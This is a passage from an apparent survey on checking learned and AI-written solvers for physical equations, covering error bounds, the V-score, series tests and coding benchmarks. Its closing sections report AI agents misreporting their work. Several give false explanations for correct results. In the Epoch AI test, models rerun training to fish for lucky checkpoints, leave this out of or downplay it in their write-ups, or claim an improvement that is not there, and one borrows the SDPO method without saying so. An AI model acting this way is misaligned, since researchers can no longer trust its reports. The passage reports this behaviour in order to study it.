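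How tight such limits are depends mostly on the stability constant. Huseynov and colleagues tried two constants on three test problems. The first, μ, is the rate at which solutions separate. The second, the Lipschitz constant used in earlier work, measures how much the velocities of two nearby solutions can differ in any direction. The table gives the errors at the final time.

| Test problem | True error | Lower limit | Upper limit using μ | Upper limit using Lipschitz constant |
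|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward spiral, 2 variables | 0.0386 | 0.0330 | 0.0601 | 22.7 |
| Decay at very different speeds, 96 variables | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Too large to plot |
| Growing oscillation, 2 variables | 0.00057 | – | 0.0226 | 5.7 × 10⁷ |

On the spiral, nearby points rotate around the centre together, which doesn't change the distance between them. The Lipschitz constant includes this rotation as if it were separation, and the exponential in the formula magnifies the overestimate. In the second test, even the better constant gives an upper limit more than 5,000 times the true error, though a guaranteed limit of 0.000065 may be enough for a user.

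The limit is also useful in training because it weights each violation by how much it will grow. On the oscillation, Huseynov and colleagues continued training one network with the ordinary loss, which gave a final error of 0.0044, and another with the limit added to the loss, which gave 0.00057. They caution that the bounds hold only while both the true solution and the network's answer stay inside the region where the constants are valid. They call the result only conditionally rigorous if some of the inputs come from samples.

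Tanaka and Yatabe (2026) object in *Learn and Verify* that researchers often estimate these constants from samples and neglect rounding errors. Their framework avoids the constants for equations of the form u′ = f(t, u) with a single unknown. First, a PINN learns an approximate solution. Two more networks then set the distances from this solution to a lower curve beneath it and an upper curve above it, and their design keeps each distance below a chosen tolerance. The lower curve must start at or below the true starting value, and its slope must never exceed the value of f on that curve. For the upper curve, both inequalities are reversed. If both curves meet their conditions throughout, a theorem guarantees that a solution exists between them.

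Software checks the conditions with interval arithmetic, starting from 100 time intervals and halving any interval where the result is inconclusive. A pass is a proof regardless of what happened during training, but a failure shows only that the approximation was too poor or the tolerance too strict.

The first test was the logistic equation u′ = u(1 − u/2), a model of population growth, from u(0) = 0.5 to t = 10. Many ordinary PINNs converged to wrong curves. Training can settle on a curve that drops to zero and stays there, because u = 0 also satisfies the equation and the curve violates it only during the drop. Tanaka and Yatabe added a penalty that steers training away from unstable solutions such as u = 0. With this penalty and four-layer networks, the check succeeded in every run at a tolerance of 0.016, in 25 per cent of runs at 0.0078 and in none at 0.0039.

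The second equation has a growth rate and a population limit that vary with time, and its solution can't be written in elementary functions. At a tolerance of 0.016, four-layer networks passed in 99 per cent of runs and six-layer networks in 41 per cent. A user could therefore choose a network size by seeing which one passes, without needing a reference answer.

The third was u′ = t² + u² from u(0) = 0, whose solution becomes infinite at a finite time. Tanaka and Yatabe proved that this happens between t = 1.9375 and t = 2.005, and the actual time is about 2.003. They had to rescale the equation by hand to handle the infinity, and they chose the lower limit in advance.

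Training took up to five minutes for the solution and three to 15 minutes for the two curves on an ordinary processor, and the check took a few seconds. Training is slow for such small equations, which conventional methods can already solve with rigorous bounds. The framework also cannot prevent small gaps from growing when the equation is unstable. In the cos t example with k = 10, a gap of 0.0001 between the upper curve and the exact solution at the start must grow to at least 2.2 by t = 1.

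### Proofs that start from a network

A small residual and a stability constant can together prove that an exact solution exists, as well as limit the error. For example, 1.4142² falls short of 2 by 0.0000384. Just above 1.4142, x² rises at a rate of at least 2.82, so it must reach 2 before x has increased by 0.000014. This proves that 2 has a square root between 1.4142 and 1.414214, without anyone calculating it exactly. Mathematicians use the same argument for differential equations, with a computer to bound the residual and the stability constant.

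Shavit, Wang and Buckmaster (2026) carried out the first half of such an argument in *Rigorously Certified Neural-Network Computation of Nonlinear Water Waves at Near-Machine Precision*. They trained PINNs to find steep waves that travel without changing shape under gravity and surface tension, and used further networks to correct the remaining error. They then converted one wave into a sum of 150 cosines plus a constant and refined it with Newton's method, which reduced the largest sampled residual from about 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁴. Using interval arithmetic, they proved that the residual is at most 1.78 × 10⁻¹³ everywhere, including between the sampled points.

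The proof concerns the sum of cosines and no longer involves the network. A language model helped write much of the verification code, but the result does not depend on trusting the model. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step, confirmed the reasoning from the interval bounds to the final statement, but took the bounds themselves as given. Shavit and colleagues say they have not proved that an exact wave exists nearby, because they have no bound on the stability constant. Without that bound, nobody can yet say how far their wave is from a true one.

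Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth frictionless flow can develop a singularity in a finite time. In *Self-Similar Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³*, Ganeshram, Duruisseaux and Anandkumar (2026) used a PINN to look for a flow that keeps its shape while shrinking towards a point. They converted the result into piecewise polynomials and proved that its maximum residual is of order 10⁻³ and its root-mean-square residual is of order 10⁻⁵.

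To complete the proof, they must show that the true flow stays close to this approximate one. *Stability Framework for the Singularity of the Euler Equations on ℝ³* (2026) reduces that task to a long but finite list of inequalities for a computer to check. Nobody has yet shown that all the inequalities hold, and some of the estimates may need refining. Ganeshram and colleagues also report that other groups obtained related results at about the same time, including one for the same unforced equations, almost entirely with language models and by a different method.

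A finished proof of this type exists for Euler flow next to a solid wall. According to *Singularity Formation* (2026), the proof started from a profile computed with a conventional numerical method. *Discovery of Unstable Singularities* (2025) reports that PINNs were the first to find the profile for that scenario. It also presents more precise training methods, intended to make networks' profiles accurate enough for proofs. Tanaka and Yatabe's enclosures are complete proofs that start from a network, but for far simpler equations.

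### Necessary conditions

Most users have neither a certified residual nor a stability constant, but they can still test properties that every correct answer must have, often with one line of code. On the steadily warmed bar, all the heat supplied must leave through the ends. The heater π² sin(πx) supplies 2π units, so the slopes of the temperature at the two ends must differ by 2π. The heater is also symmetric about the middle, so the temperature must be too.

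An answer that fails either test is wrong, but a wrong answer can pass both. The curve πx(1 − x) is symmetric, is zero at both ends and loses exactly 2π units of heat, but its temperature in the middle is 0.785 instead of 1. The residual would show that this curve is wrong. Neither the residual nor the heat flow would show the error in the program with a conductivity of 1.01 if the tester computed them with that conductivity.

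A fluid at rest satisfies the Euler equations exactly, conserves everything and has every symmetry, so it would pass checks on all three. Ganeshram and colleagues had to add constraints to keep their network from settling on trivial solutions like this. Training failed to converge, however, when they forced a mirror symmetry along the axis of the flow. Their profile fades slowly enough with distance that theorems ruling out such flows do not apply. When they left the rate of shrinking free, training brought it close to the value favoured on theoretical grounds. Both findings are reassuring, but a wrong profile could also have these properties.

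Musah (2026), in *Inverted model selection in physics-informed neural networks*, studies what happens when a network can trade one requirement against another. For example, the bar's equation can be split into two parts, −q′ = f and q = u′, with a network returning u and q separately. If the network returns the right q but u = 0, the first equation holds exactly and the temperature u is completely wrong. A tester who checks only the first equation will prefer this network to one that approximates both u and q well but leaves a small residual in that equation.

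Musah trained pairs of networks that differed only in how they handled an identity like q = u′. One network satisfied it by construction, and the other was trained with a penalty of weight 0.001 for violating it. The table gives the number of pairs in which the penalised network had the lower equation residual but failed the admissibility checks, while its partner passed them.

| Comparison | Pairs in which the lower residual went to the inadmissible network |
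|---|---|
| Poisson's equation in two dimensions | 23 of 32 |
| Steady Burgers' equation | 30 of 32 |
| Both together | 53 of 64 |
| Six kinds of network on Burgers' equation | 46 of 48 |

As Musah points out, this is roughly what one should expect. A network that is free to break the identity has more ways to reduce the other residual, and a penalty with so small a weight hardly restrains it. Musah did not compare the pairs with a reference solution, so they do not measure error, and "worse" here means that a network broke a required identity. Adding the identity's residual to the score, with a sensible weight, would have revealed the violation in many of these networks. The practical lesson is to report the residual of every equation separately.

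Musah's admissibility checks require the identity and the boundary values to hold to within a mean squared error of 10⁻⁶. They also require a certain integral to be zero, whatever the source. In a swirling flow inside a disc, for instance, the flow only moves the swirl around, so the total effect of that transport must be zero. The answer must also contain more than a minimal amount of swirl, which rules out a fluid at rest. Only networks that pass all four checks are compared by residual. The table shows the results for the swirling flow driven by a ring-shaped source.

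| Candidate | Equation residual | Violation of the identity | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | About 10⁻²⁴ | Pass |
| Penalty with weight 0.001 | 0.00601 | 3.3 | Fail |
| Identity by construction | 0.00609 | 0 | Pass |
| Built-in pattern, source removed | 0.00635 | 0 | Pass |
| Built-in pattern, source present | 0.0868 | 0 | Pass |
| Penalty with weight 1 | 0.112 | 0.0071 | Fail |

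The checks missed an artefact in the two networks with a built-in pattern. Musah had added a term that pulled the swirl towards four chosen places, as a researcher might do to encourage an expected structure. The resulting flow met every condition. Musah then removed the source that was supposed to drive the flow and trained the network again. Nearly all the swirl remained, so it had come from the built-in pattern, not the equation.

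This is a single-author preprint, and some of its numbers are inconsistent. The gap between the two lowest network residuals on the swirling flow is 9.37 per cent in the text but just over 1 per cent in the table. The share of swirl that remained after the source was removed is 97 per cent in the abstract and 95 per cent in the body. The counts are clear enough to show that the effect occurs, but only for small problems and a very weak penalty.

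Removing the source is worth doing whenever a researcher has built an expected structure into a network. It takes one more training run and no reference solution. Like the other checks, it catches only certain mistakes. The bar program with the wrong conductivity passes because it correctly returns zero everywhere with the heater off, but its temperatures are still 1 per cent too low with the heater on.

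## Extrapolating from tractable cases to hard ones

Certified error bounds exist for only a few classes of equation, and a wrong answer can pass the cheaper checks. People who apply a learned solver to a problem that nobody has solved therefore rely mostly on its record on other problems. Written out in full, their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The solver succeeds on tractable cases.
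2. Its failures depend on identifiable features of a problem, such as the smoothness of the solution, its effective dimension, stiffness (changes at very different speeds), frustration, or distance from the training data.
3. The tractable cases cover the range of those features found in the hard cases.
4. The solver will therefore succeed on the hard cases.

Users of the bar program argue the same way, but they have a theorem that bounds the error on any smooth temperature profile. Learned solvers generally have no such theorem, so each premise needs its own evidence.

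### Why coverage is the weakest premise

Checking whether a solver succeeds on tractable cases is easy, though a low error can be misleading. The deep BSDE method came within half a per cent of the reference on three equations with 100 variables, but so did a calculation that set every gradient to zero.

The premise about features fails when the list omits the one that matters. On one problem, whether the deep BSDE method diverged probably depended on the length of the time horizon, not on the number of variables, which anyone listing features would probably have put first. The networks that Yehuda and colleagues trained on database queries relied on some property of the generating recipe that nobody had thought to list.

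Coverage is even weaker because tractable cases are not a random sample of problems. They are often tractable because they lack the feature that makes the others hard.

| Source of the known answer | What it needs | What its cases tend to lack |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Uniform materials and simple shapes | Abrupt changes and awkward shapes |
| Fine grid | A few variables | Many variables |
| Reduction to one variable | Symmetry | High effective dimension |
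| Manufactured solution | A function that is easy to differentiate | Shocks and singularities |

Unless NP equals coNP, no fast program can produce every instance of an NP-hard yes/no question with the correct label, so a test made by generating problems from their answers always misses some instances.

Quantum annealing is a clear example of this selection. An annealer starts in an easily prepared state and slowly changes the problem into the one of interest. The time it needs grows as the inverse square of the smallest gap between the lowest and second-lowest energies along the way. In *A fidelity metric for quantum annealing*, Gouraud, Srdinšek and Waintal (2026) observe that problems with large gaps, where an annealer can succeed, tend to be easy for ordinary computers too. There is strong evidence that the gap shrinks exponentially with size in hard problems, although they say that this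 connection is not fully established. A tester who relies on ordinary computers for the right answers will therefore mostly test the annealer on the problems where it performs best.

### The V-score

Physicists who study many interacting quantum particles have made the best-developed attempt to calibrate this kind of extrapolation. One of their standard models is a grid of N spins, each either up or down when measured. The quantum state of the grid is a list of 2ᴺ numbers, one for each arrangement of the spins, so describing 40 spins takes about a trillion numbers. The Hamiltonian assigns an energy to every state. Physicists want the state with the lowest energy, the ground state, because it determines how the material behaves near absolute zero.

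A neural quantum state replaces the list of numbers with a network that takes an arrangement and returns its number. Training samples arrangements, estimates the average energy and adjusts the network to lower it, so it needs no solved examples. No state has an average energy below the ground-state energy, so the lower of two average energies is always closer to it. But this comparison does not show how far the lower one is from the ground-state energy.

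Wu, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Variational Benchmarks for Quantum Many-Body Problems*, proposed a score that estimates the remaining distance:

V-score = N × Var E / (E − E∞)²

E is the average energy of the computed state, and Var E is the variance of its energy, which is zero for the exact ground state. E∞ is the average energy of a completely random state, and subtracting it makes the score independent of where the zero of energy is set. N is the number of spins, or of particles in models of electrons, and including it makes scores comparable across system sizes. All of these quantities can be computed without knowing the right answer.

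Two spins that have lower energy when they point in opposite directions show how the V-score works. In suitable units the ground state has energy −3, the three other states have energy 1, and E∞ is 0. Suppose a network returns a state that is 99 per cent ground state and 1 per cent one of the others. Its average energy is −2.96 and the variance of its energy is 0.158, so its V-score is 0.036. The energy error, as a fraction of the distance from the ground state to E∞, is 0.013. Halving the 1 per cent share roughly halves both the V-score and the energy error.

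Wu and colleagues then compared the V-score with the true error wherever they had an exact energy. Some of these energies came from exact diagonalisation, which works with the whole list of numbers describing the state and is practical only for small systems. Others came from quantum Monte Carlo, a random sampling method that, for certain larger systems, is exact apart from statistical error. They tested states computed by many methods, including neural networks and simulated quantum circuits. On logarithmic axes the points followed a line of slope one, so the error was proportional to the V-score. If the published constant refers to natural logarithms, the error was about a sixth of the score. Wu and colleagues claim only that the score gives the error's order of magnitude.

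They used this relation to rank systems whose exact energy nobody knows. Each system gets the score of the method that found the lowest energy for it.

| System | Typical V-score |
|---|---|
| Chains of spins | Below 10⁻⁸ |
| Unfrustrated magnets on a square grid | Below 10⁻⁴ |
| Hubbard model in two dimensions | About 10⁻² |
| Magnets on kagome or pyrochlore lattices | Above 10⁻² |

The Hubbard model describes electrons that hop between neighbouring sites and repel each other when two share a site. Physicists study it partly to understand high-temperature superconductors. Kagome lattices consist of triangles that share corners, and pyrochlore lattices consist of tetrahedra that share corners, which makes magnets on these lattices strongly frustrated.

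Exact diagonalisation gives exact energies for frustrated systems, but only small ones. Quantum Monte Carlo gives them for large systems, but it breaks down for most frustrated magnets and many systems of electrons because of the sign problem, in which positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The calibration can therefore include small frustrated systems and large unfrustrated ones, but the V-score is most needed for systems that are both large and frustrated. Using it there assumes that the relation between score and error stays the same when size and frustration are combined, and there are no exact energies to test that assumption.

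### Whether the trend has held

Later studies have found the same relation where they could check it. *Hybrid between biologically and quantum-inspired many-body states* (2025) reports that accuracy correlates very well with the V-score on a spin model without a sign problem. *Leveraging recurrence in neural network wavefunctions for large-scale simulations of Heisenberg antiferromagnets* (2025) finds a linear relation for an unfrustrated magnet on a square grid. That study does not settle whether the relation continues for grids wider than 16 sites, where some of the energy errors diverge.

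*Compact Projected Pfaffian States for Rydberg-Blockaded Quantum Spin Systems* (2026) applies the score to a new kind of system, in which an excited atom prevents its neighbours from being excited. The paper compares its results with exact diagonalisation, but cautions that nobody has independently established the score's quantitative use in such systems and that the score's values are not rigorous error bounds.

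These studies found no counterexample to the trend. But a study can check the trend only where a trusted energy exists, so the new evidence, like the original calibration, comes from tractable cases.

### What would break it

The simplest failure is a solver that settles on the wrong state. Every state with a definite energy has zero variance, so an exact excited state has a V-score of zero. In the two-spin example, a network that returned one of the states with energy 1 would have a V-score of zero and an error of 133 per cent. That energy is above E∞, so the error would be easy to spot, but a large system can have many excited states just above the ground state. *Ansätz Expressivity and Optimization in Variational Quantum Simulations of Transverse-field Ising Model* (2026) warns for this reason that variance is a useful measure of precision only when the state is already close to the ground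 state.

Wu and colleagues prove that the V-score can understate the error without limit but can overstate it only up to a limit. They do not expect anyone to find a score that is provably reliable for every system, because such a score would also solve NP-hard problems.

Small energy gaps also weaken the relation. Wu and colleagues show that if a nearly correct state contains a little of a single excited state, at a gap Δ above the ground state energy E₀, then

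V-score / relative error ≈ N Δ / (E∞ − E₀)

For 100 spins with a ground state 100 units below E∞, the V-score equals the relative error when the gap is 1 unit, but is only a hundredth of the error when the gap is 0.01. Gaps become small near many phase transitions, so a calibration on systems with large gaps could make a network look more accurate than it is near a transition.

The energy error is tiny in that example because the contaminating state has almost the right energy, but other properties can still be badly wrong. *Certification failure in variational-principle observables* (Manchanda, 2026) proves that if the energy is within ε of the true value, another property may be off by about √(2εχ), where χ measures how strongly that property responds to a small push. Reducing the energy error a hundredfold therefore tightens this limit only tenfold.

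Manchanda simulated a quantum computer finding the ground state of a chain of 12 spins whose true magnetisation is zero. At one setting, a general-purpose circuit had an energy error of 0.08, in units of the coupling between neighbours, and a magnetisation of 0.72 out of a possible 1. A circuit with the problem's up–down symmetry built in gave zero magnetisation at every setting.

Viteritti, Rende and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Variational Bias*, found the same problem with neural networks on the Hubbard model. They trained three networks with different output layers on an 8 × 8 grid with one-eighth of the electrons missing. The energies per site were −0.7451, −0.7465 and −0.7471, and the variance per site was 0.037 for each, so by Wu and colleagues' formula all three V-scores are about 0.006. But one network had much stronger magnetic stripes than another, and its measure of superconductivity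 was about a quarter as large.

When Viteritti and colleagues imposed the symmetries of the grid, the variances fell to between 0.016 and 0.019 and the networks gave compatible pictures, in which superconductivity and stripes coexist. Comparing networks with different biases revealed that the earlier pictures conflicted, which the V-score would not have shown. In *Neural quantum states in condensed matter*, Rigo, Wurst and colleagues (2026) also recommend confirming results with several architectures, and note that published studies of this model with comparable energies still disagree about the nature of the ground state.

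### Series tests

In a series test, a researcher solves problems of increasing size, dimension or difficulty, measures the error on each, and asks whether the trend can be extended. Rende, Sinibaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Neural-Network Quantum States*, ran one on four magnets, with grids from 12 × 12 to 20 × 20 spins. They measured the V-score, since exact energies are not available for the frustrated magnets at these sizes. For each magnet, the score fell as a power of the training compute f:

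V-score = A f⁻ᵅ Nᵝ

The fitted α and β were nearly equal, and the compute for a given network grows roughly in proportion to N, so grid size cancels out and the same network reaches about the same score on every grid. The exponent α depended strongly on frustration. The last column below is derived from α.

| Magnet | α | Extra compute to cut the V-score tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 1.29 | 6 times |
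| Square grid with competing couplings | 0.86 | 15 times |
| Triangular grid | 0.54 | 70 times |
| Triangular grid with competing couplings | 0.40 | 320 times |

Quantum Monte Carlo gives the correct energy on the unfrustrated square grid. A user who measured the exponent there and used it to estimate the compute for the most frustrated magnet would allow about one-fiftieth of what is needed. This is good evidence that frustration belongs on the list of features, and that a solver's success on unfrustrated magnets is a poor guide to its success on frustrated ones.

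The last column also extends the trend far beyond the data. The main runs used networks of two to eight layers, so the compute for a given grid varied by only a factor of about four. When Rende and colleagues tried up to 20 layers on one of the magnets, the improvement began to level off beyond 12. Using more samples did not help, so they suspect that training fails to find good parameters for very deep networks. They also trained each network three times and reported the best run. This is fair if users do the same, which they can because computing the V-score doesn't require a known answer.

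A smooth trend can make gradual failure unlikely. If the error per spin stays level from 144 spins to 400, it probably won't triple at 500. But a trend cannot rule out that larger problems have a different kind of answer. Suppose a magnet has two competing states on an L × L grid, one with energy −1 − 1/L² per spin and the other with energy −1.01. The first state has the lower energy on every grid narrower than 10 spins. A solver that always returned it would be exactly right at widths of 4, 6 and 8, and its energies would lie on a smooth curve. At a width of 20 it would return the wrong kind of state, with an energy 0.7 per cent too high. If the returned state had a definite energy, its V-score would be zero at every width.

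Some patterns in real materials may appear only when they have enough space. Rigo and colleagues report a consensus that one form of the Hubbard model has stripes that repeat every eight sites. A grid four sites wide cannot hold one full repeat, so a series of narrow grids could miss the pattern.

A series is more convincing when it crosses a transition whose position is known. *Accurate neural quantum states for interacting lattice bosons* (Denis and Carleo, 2024) studies particles that hop between sites and repel each other. Weak repulsion lets them flow without friction, while strong repulsion locks one particle to each site. Quantum Monte Carlo puts the transition at a repulsion of about 16.7 times the hopping strength. Denis and Carleo trained networks on grids up to 20 × 20 and plotted a rescaled measure of the flowing state against the repulsion. Curves for different grid sizes should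 cross at the transition, and theirs crossed close to the Monte Carlo value. An earlier, simpler type of wave function had put the transition near 21. The test shows that these networks can follow a change of state, at least in a system without a sign problem.

Trends across dimensions need the same care, because adding variables can make a problem easier, as it did for the manufactured solution from Hu and colleagues. Scoring a simple baseline at every dimension would reveal this.

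### Testing where the method is known to fail

If users are wrong about why a solver has worked so far, they cannot predict where it will stop working. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Eulig, 2026) documents this kind of error in AI agents that do science. The agents had to find a way to tell muons from electrons by the arrival times of light in a simulated detector buried in ice. In 7 of 28 runs, the agent reached a result that held up on its own data but defended it with a false explanation or a generalisation that the data contradicted.

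Three of these agents calculated the fraction of photons that arrived in the first fifth or quarter of each event's duration. At 10 metres from the detector, the fraction was 92 per cent for electrons and 69 per cent for muons. The agents took this to mean that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. But electron events had about eight times as many photons, and a few late ones stretched the duration so much that most of the others fell in the first quarter. In the first nanosecond, the fraction was higher for muons, at 37 per cent compared with 17 per cent for electrons. At 25 metres, where both particles produced only about four photons, the agents' measure was 51 per cent for each. The method had worked because of the difference in photon count, which the agents' explanations did not mention.

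Eulig proposes turning an agent's explanation into a prediction about which particle should score higher, and testing it at a neighbouring setting the agent did not use to support its claim. This check flagged four of the seven cases. The other three required recomputing the data with a measure already known to be sound, which is impossible for a new problem. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so flagging all seven cases does not give a detection rate. A wrong explanation can also pass if its prediction is correct at the setting tested.

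Eulig recommends that benchmarks include a setting where a method is known to break down and score whether the AI identifies the boundary. The study shows that the failure occurs but doesn't show how often. It covers one simulated task, and one person classified the runs. The models were Claude Opus 4.6 and two versions of Gemini 2.5, which stronger models have since replaced.

The proposal also suits learned solvers. For example, before trusting a stable training run on an unsolved problem, a user of the deep BSDE method or its variants could try the one-variable problem on which these methods are known to fail. Users of the V-score could run a similar test by deliberately training networks towards an excited state and seeing which other checks detect the error.

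### Answers that arrive later

Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, review the verification of AI in particle physics and cosmology, where the right answer is usually unknown. Physicists know the truth in simulated data because they put it there, but the simulation may not match reality. They can also use control regions, parts of the real data where they expect no new effect, but that expectation is an assumption. Training a model to ignore the differences between two simulators does not solve the problem, since nature may differ from both. Grosso and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully validate a method on situations not yet observed, which is where discoveries would be made.

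They recommend that AI agents tune an analysis only on simulated data and physicists keep the real data for the final statistical test. This stops the agent from fitting the analysis to random fluctuations, and the final run may expose bugs, but the correct answer remains unknown.

Protein-structure contests provide a blind test of learned solvers. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, the organisers publish the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured, or soon will, but have not yet released. Teams submit predicted shapes, and independent assessors compare them with the measurements. Teams cannot tune their methods to unpublished answers or drop the proteins they got wrong. In the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 had a median score of about 92 out of 100, which was strong evidence because the test was blind. The targets are mostly proteins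 whose shapes a laboratory can measure, however, so a high score is much weaker evidence about proteins that have no fixed shape.

Neural operators and PINNs for equations in two or three dimensions are the easiest learned solvers to test this way. One team can record its predictions, and another can then run a slow conventional solver on problems it chooses. For search problems, organisers can test solvers on planted problems whose answers they keep sealed, provided that planting does not make the problems easy. Learned weather models can be checked against the observed weather every day, though a bad forecast may come from errors in the starting measurements instead of the solver.

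For quantum many-body systems, a later result can refute a claimed ground-state energy more easily than confirm it. Any lower energy shows that the earlier state was not the ground state, as happened on the 8 × 8 Hubbard grid when Viteritti and colleagues lowered the best published energy per site from −0.7447 to −0.7506. Experiments with cold atoms could in principle give an independent answer for some of these models. But Gouraud and colleagues estimate that their classical calculations for up to 100,000 atoms are accurate to about one part in 10,000, far better than current machines built from the same kind of atoms. For now, the calculations are therefore more useful for checking the machines than the reverse.

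If a nonlinear equation with 100 variables has no formula for its solution and no other method can solve it, the right answer may never be available to check a learned solver against. When such an equation prices a contract on 100 shares, the contract's later market price does not provide the right answer, because the market need not follow the equation.

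## Constructed problems as tests of general-purpose AI systems

A user with an unsolved equation can also ask a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, to write a conventional solver for it. The resulting program computes on a grid like other conventional solvers, so the method of manufactured solutions can test it with almost no changes. But the user usually also wants to know whether the model will write a correct program for a different equation, and no theorem guarantees this when the first program is correct.

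### Language models that write PDE solvers

*PDEAgent-Bench* (2026) tests AI models on 645 problems from 11 families of equation, including heat flow, waves, elastic solids and several kinds of fluid flow. Given the equation, the shape of the region, the source terms, and the boundary and starting conditions, the model has to write a program that solves the problem with one of three standard libraries for the finite element method. This method divides the region into small cells and represents the solution by a simple function on each. Where possible, the benchmark uses problems derived from a solution chosen in advance. For the others, it uses a reference solution computed with finer meshes, higher-order methods and stricter tolerances.

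Each program must pass three checks in turn. It must run and return numbers in the right format. Its error must be at most ten times that of a baseline program on the same problem, or one part in a million if that is larger. It must take at most three times as long as the baseline. The table gives the percentage of problems on which a single attempt passed all three checks, when the model could not run its code first.

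| Model | DOLFINx (645 problems) | Firedrake (510) | deal.II (313) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.1% | 32.4% | 32.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.8% | 45.9% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46.0% | 38.0% | 19.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 23.4% | 22.9% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 0.0% |

The weakest models mostly failed to produce code that ran, while the stronger ones often produced code that ran but gave a wrong answer. On Firedrake, 40 per cent of Gemini 3.1 Pro's programs ran but were too inaccurate, and fewer than 40 per cent passed. Letting GPT-5.4 submit up to three programs, with error messages between attempts, raised its score on DOLFINx from 46 to 60 per cent.

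The accuracy check is looser than a numerical analyst's because it measures one error instead of the rate at which the error falls. For example, the bar program with the wrong conductivity gives temperatures 0.99 per cent too low on fine grids. If the baseline were the correct program on ten intervals, its error would be 0.83 per cent and the limit 8.3 per cent, so the faulty program would pass easily. With a baseline on 80 intervals, the limit would be 0.13 per cent and the faulty program would fail on any fine grid. It would still pass on nine intervals, however, because its grid and conductivity errors would almost cancel, leaving an error of 0.02 per cent.

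A language model could also pass without solving anything. Anyone who has seen the example can infer the temperature sin(πx) from the heater π² sin(πx), and in a time-dependent problem the starting condition is the chosen solution at time zero. A model that recognised the pattern could write a program that returns the formula, and that program would pass all three checks. Most passing programs probably did not do this. Those on DOLFINx had average errors between 0.0002 and 0.002, about what solving on a grid would produce, whereas a formula would be exact apart from rounding. However, these averages do not rule out individual cases.

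Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 17 finite-element tasks, mostly from solid mechanics, and compared their output with that of reference programs. Claude Fable 5.1 was right in 87 per cent of its trials without running any code. These scores are not comparable with those from PDEAgent-Bench, because the task descriptions specify the numerical formulation, which PDEAgent-Bench leaves to the model. Success varied widely between tasks. Fourteen of the fifteen models built one kind of mesh correctly in all five trials, but the models failed in 71 of 75 trials to write the functions needed for a particular triangular cell.

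When Claude Opus 5 could run and revise its code, it had a 96.5 per cent chance of writing at least one correct program in three attempts, but only a 77.1 per cent chance of getting all three right. The lower figure matters more to a user without a reference solution, who cannot tell which of the three programs to keep.

The models' own tests did little to distinguish good programs from bad ones. Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 wrong programs that AI agents (models that can run code and act on the results) had submitted as finished. In 73 per cent of cases the agent's tests covered too little. In 70 per cent the agent relied on generic consistency checks, which a wrong answer can pass, as πx(1 − x) did on the bar. In 28.5 per cent the tests contained the same error as the program, just as a wrong diffusivity can spoil both the training and the held-out pairs of a neural operator. Three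 language models classified the cases and agreed completely on only 104 of them. A fourth decided the rest, so the percentages are rough.

Splitting the work between two agents may help. When one agent wrote the program and the other tested it without seeing its source code, the pair had an 88.8 per cent chance of three correct programs out of three. But the agents were Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and Hamdi and colleagues did not run either model alone, so some or all of the gain may come from stronger models.

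### Solving the wrong equation

A generated program can also solve the wrong problem accurately. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, asked three language models to set up 220 simulations in MOOSE, a finite-element package whose input files list each term of the equation as a separate object. Between 41 and 60 per cent of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested. Among the cases that Song and colleagues solved and could compare with a reference, 56 of the 63 faulty files gave a solution more than 1 per cent away from it, against 6 of the 48 files that passed every check.

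Their checker finds such mistakes without solving anything. It reads the terms off the file and compares them with those in an expert's file. Before relying on it, they tested it on cases with known answers, much as Knupp planted faults for Salari. They rewrote the expert files in 962 ways that leave the physics unchanged, for example by reordering terms or splitting one into two, and the checker accepted them all. They also made 1,313 changes that alter the physics. The checker flagged 1,286 of these and neither flagged nor accepted the other 27.

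A checker of this kind depends on a correct statement of the problem. Even the expert files contained errors, and a revision fixed 38 terms in 34 of them. When a user has no expert file, the checker has to compare the program with the language model's reading of the request. When that reading was wrong, the checker's reports led some models to change correct code to match the mistake.

Classical numerical checks are also useful for generated code. *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (2026) reports that an AI agent applying such checks cut the rate of silent failures from 42 to 1.5 per cent across 134 test cases.

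### Answers that the model has not seen

Language models train on much of the published literature, so their training data may include the answer to a published problem. Testers therefore look for problems with known answers that could not be in the training data.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The known answer was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-made method in which a language model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the SDPO paper, were each asked to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying older methods. But it made training much slower, and achieved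 only 15 per cent of the gain when given equal running time. Fable 5 reported an improvement, but its method did not produce one.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its write-up. The researchers could measure the size of any improvement against SDPO's score, but they had to check each result themselves to find out which improvements were real.

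An answer withheld from a test can still reach models through their training data. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its test, and both had probably trained on the SDPO paper. Astra searched the code it was given for "SDPO" and achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Neither model fully matched the human result, so knowing the answer was not enough to carry it out. The test uses one method from one field, so the percentage of that method's gain a model achieves does not measure general research ability.

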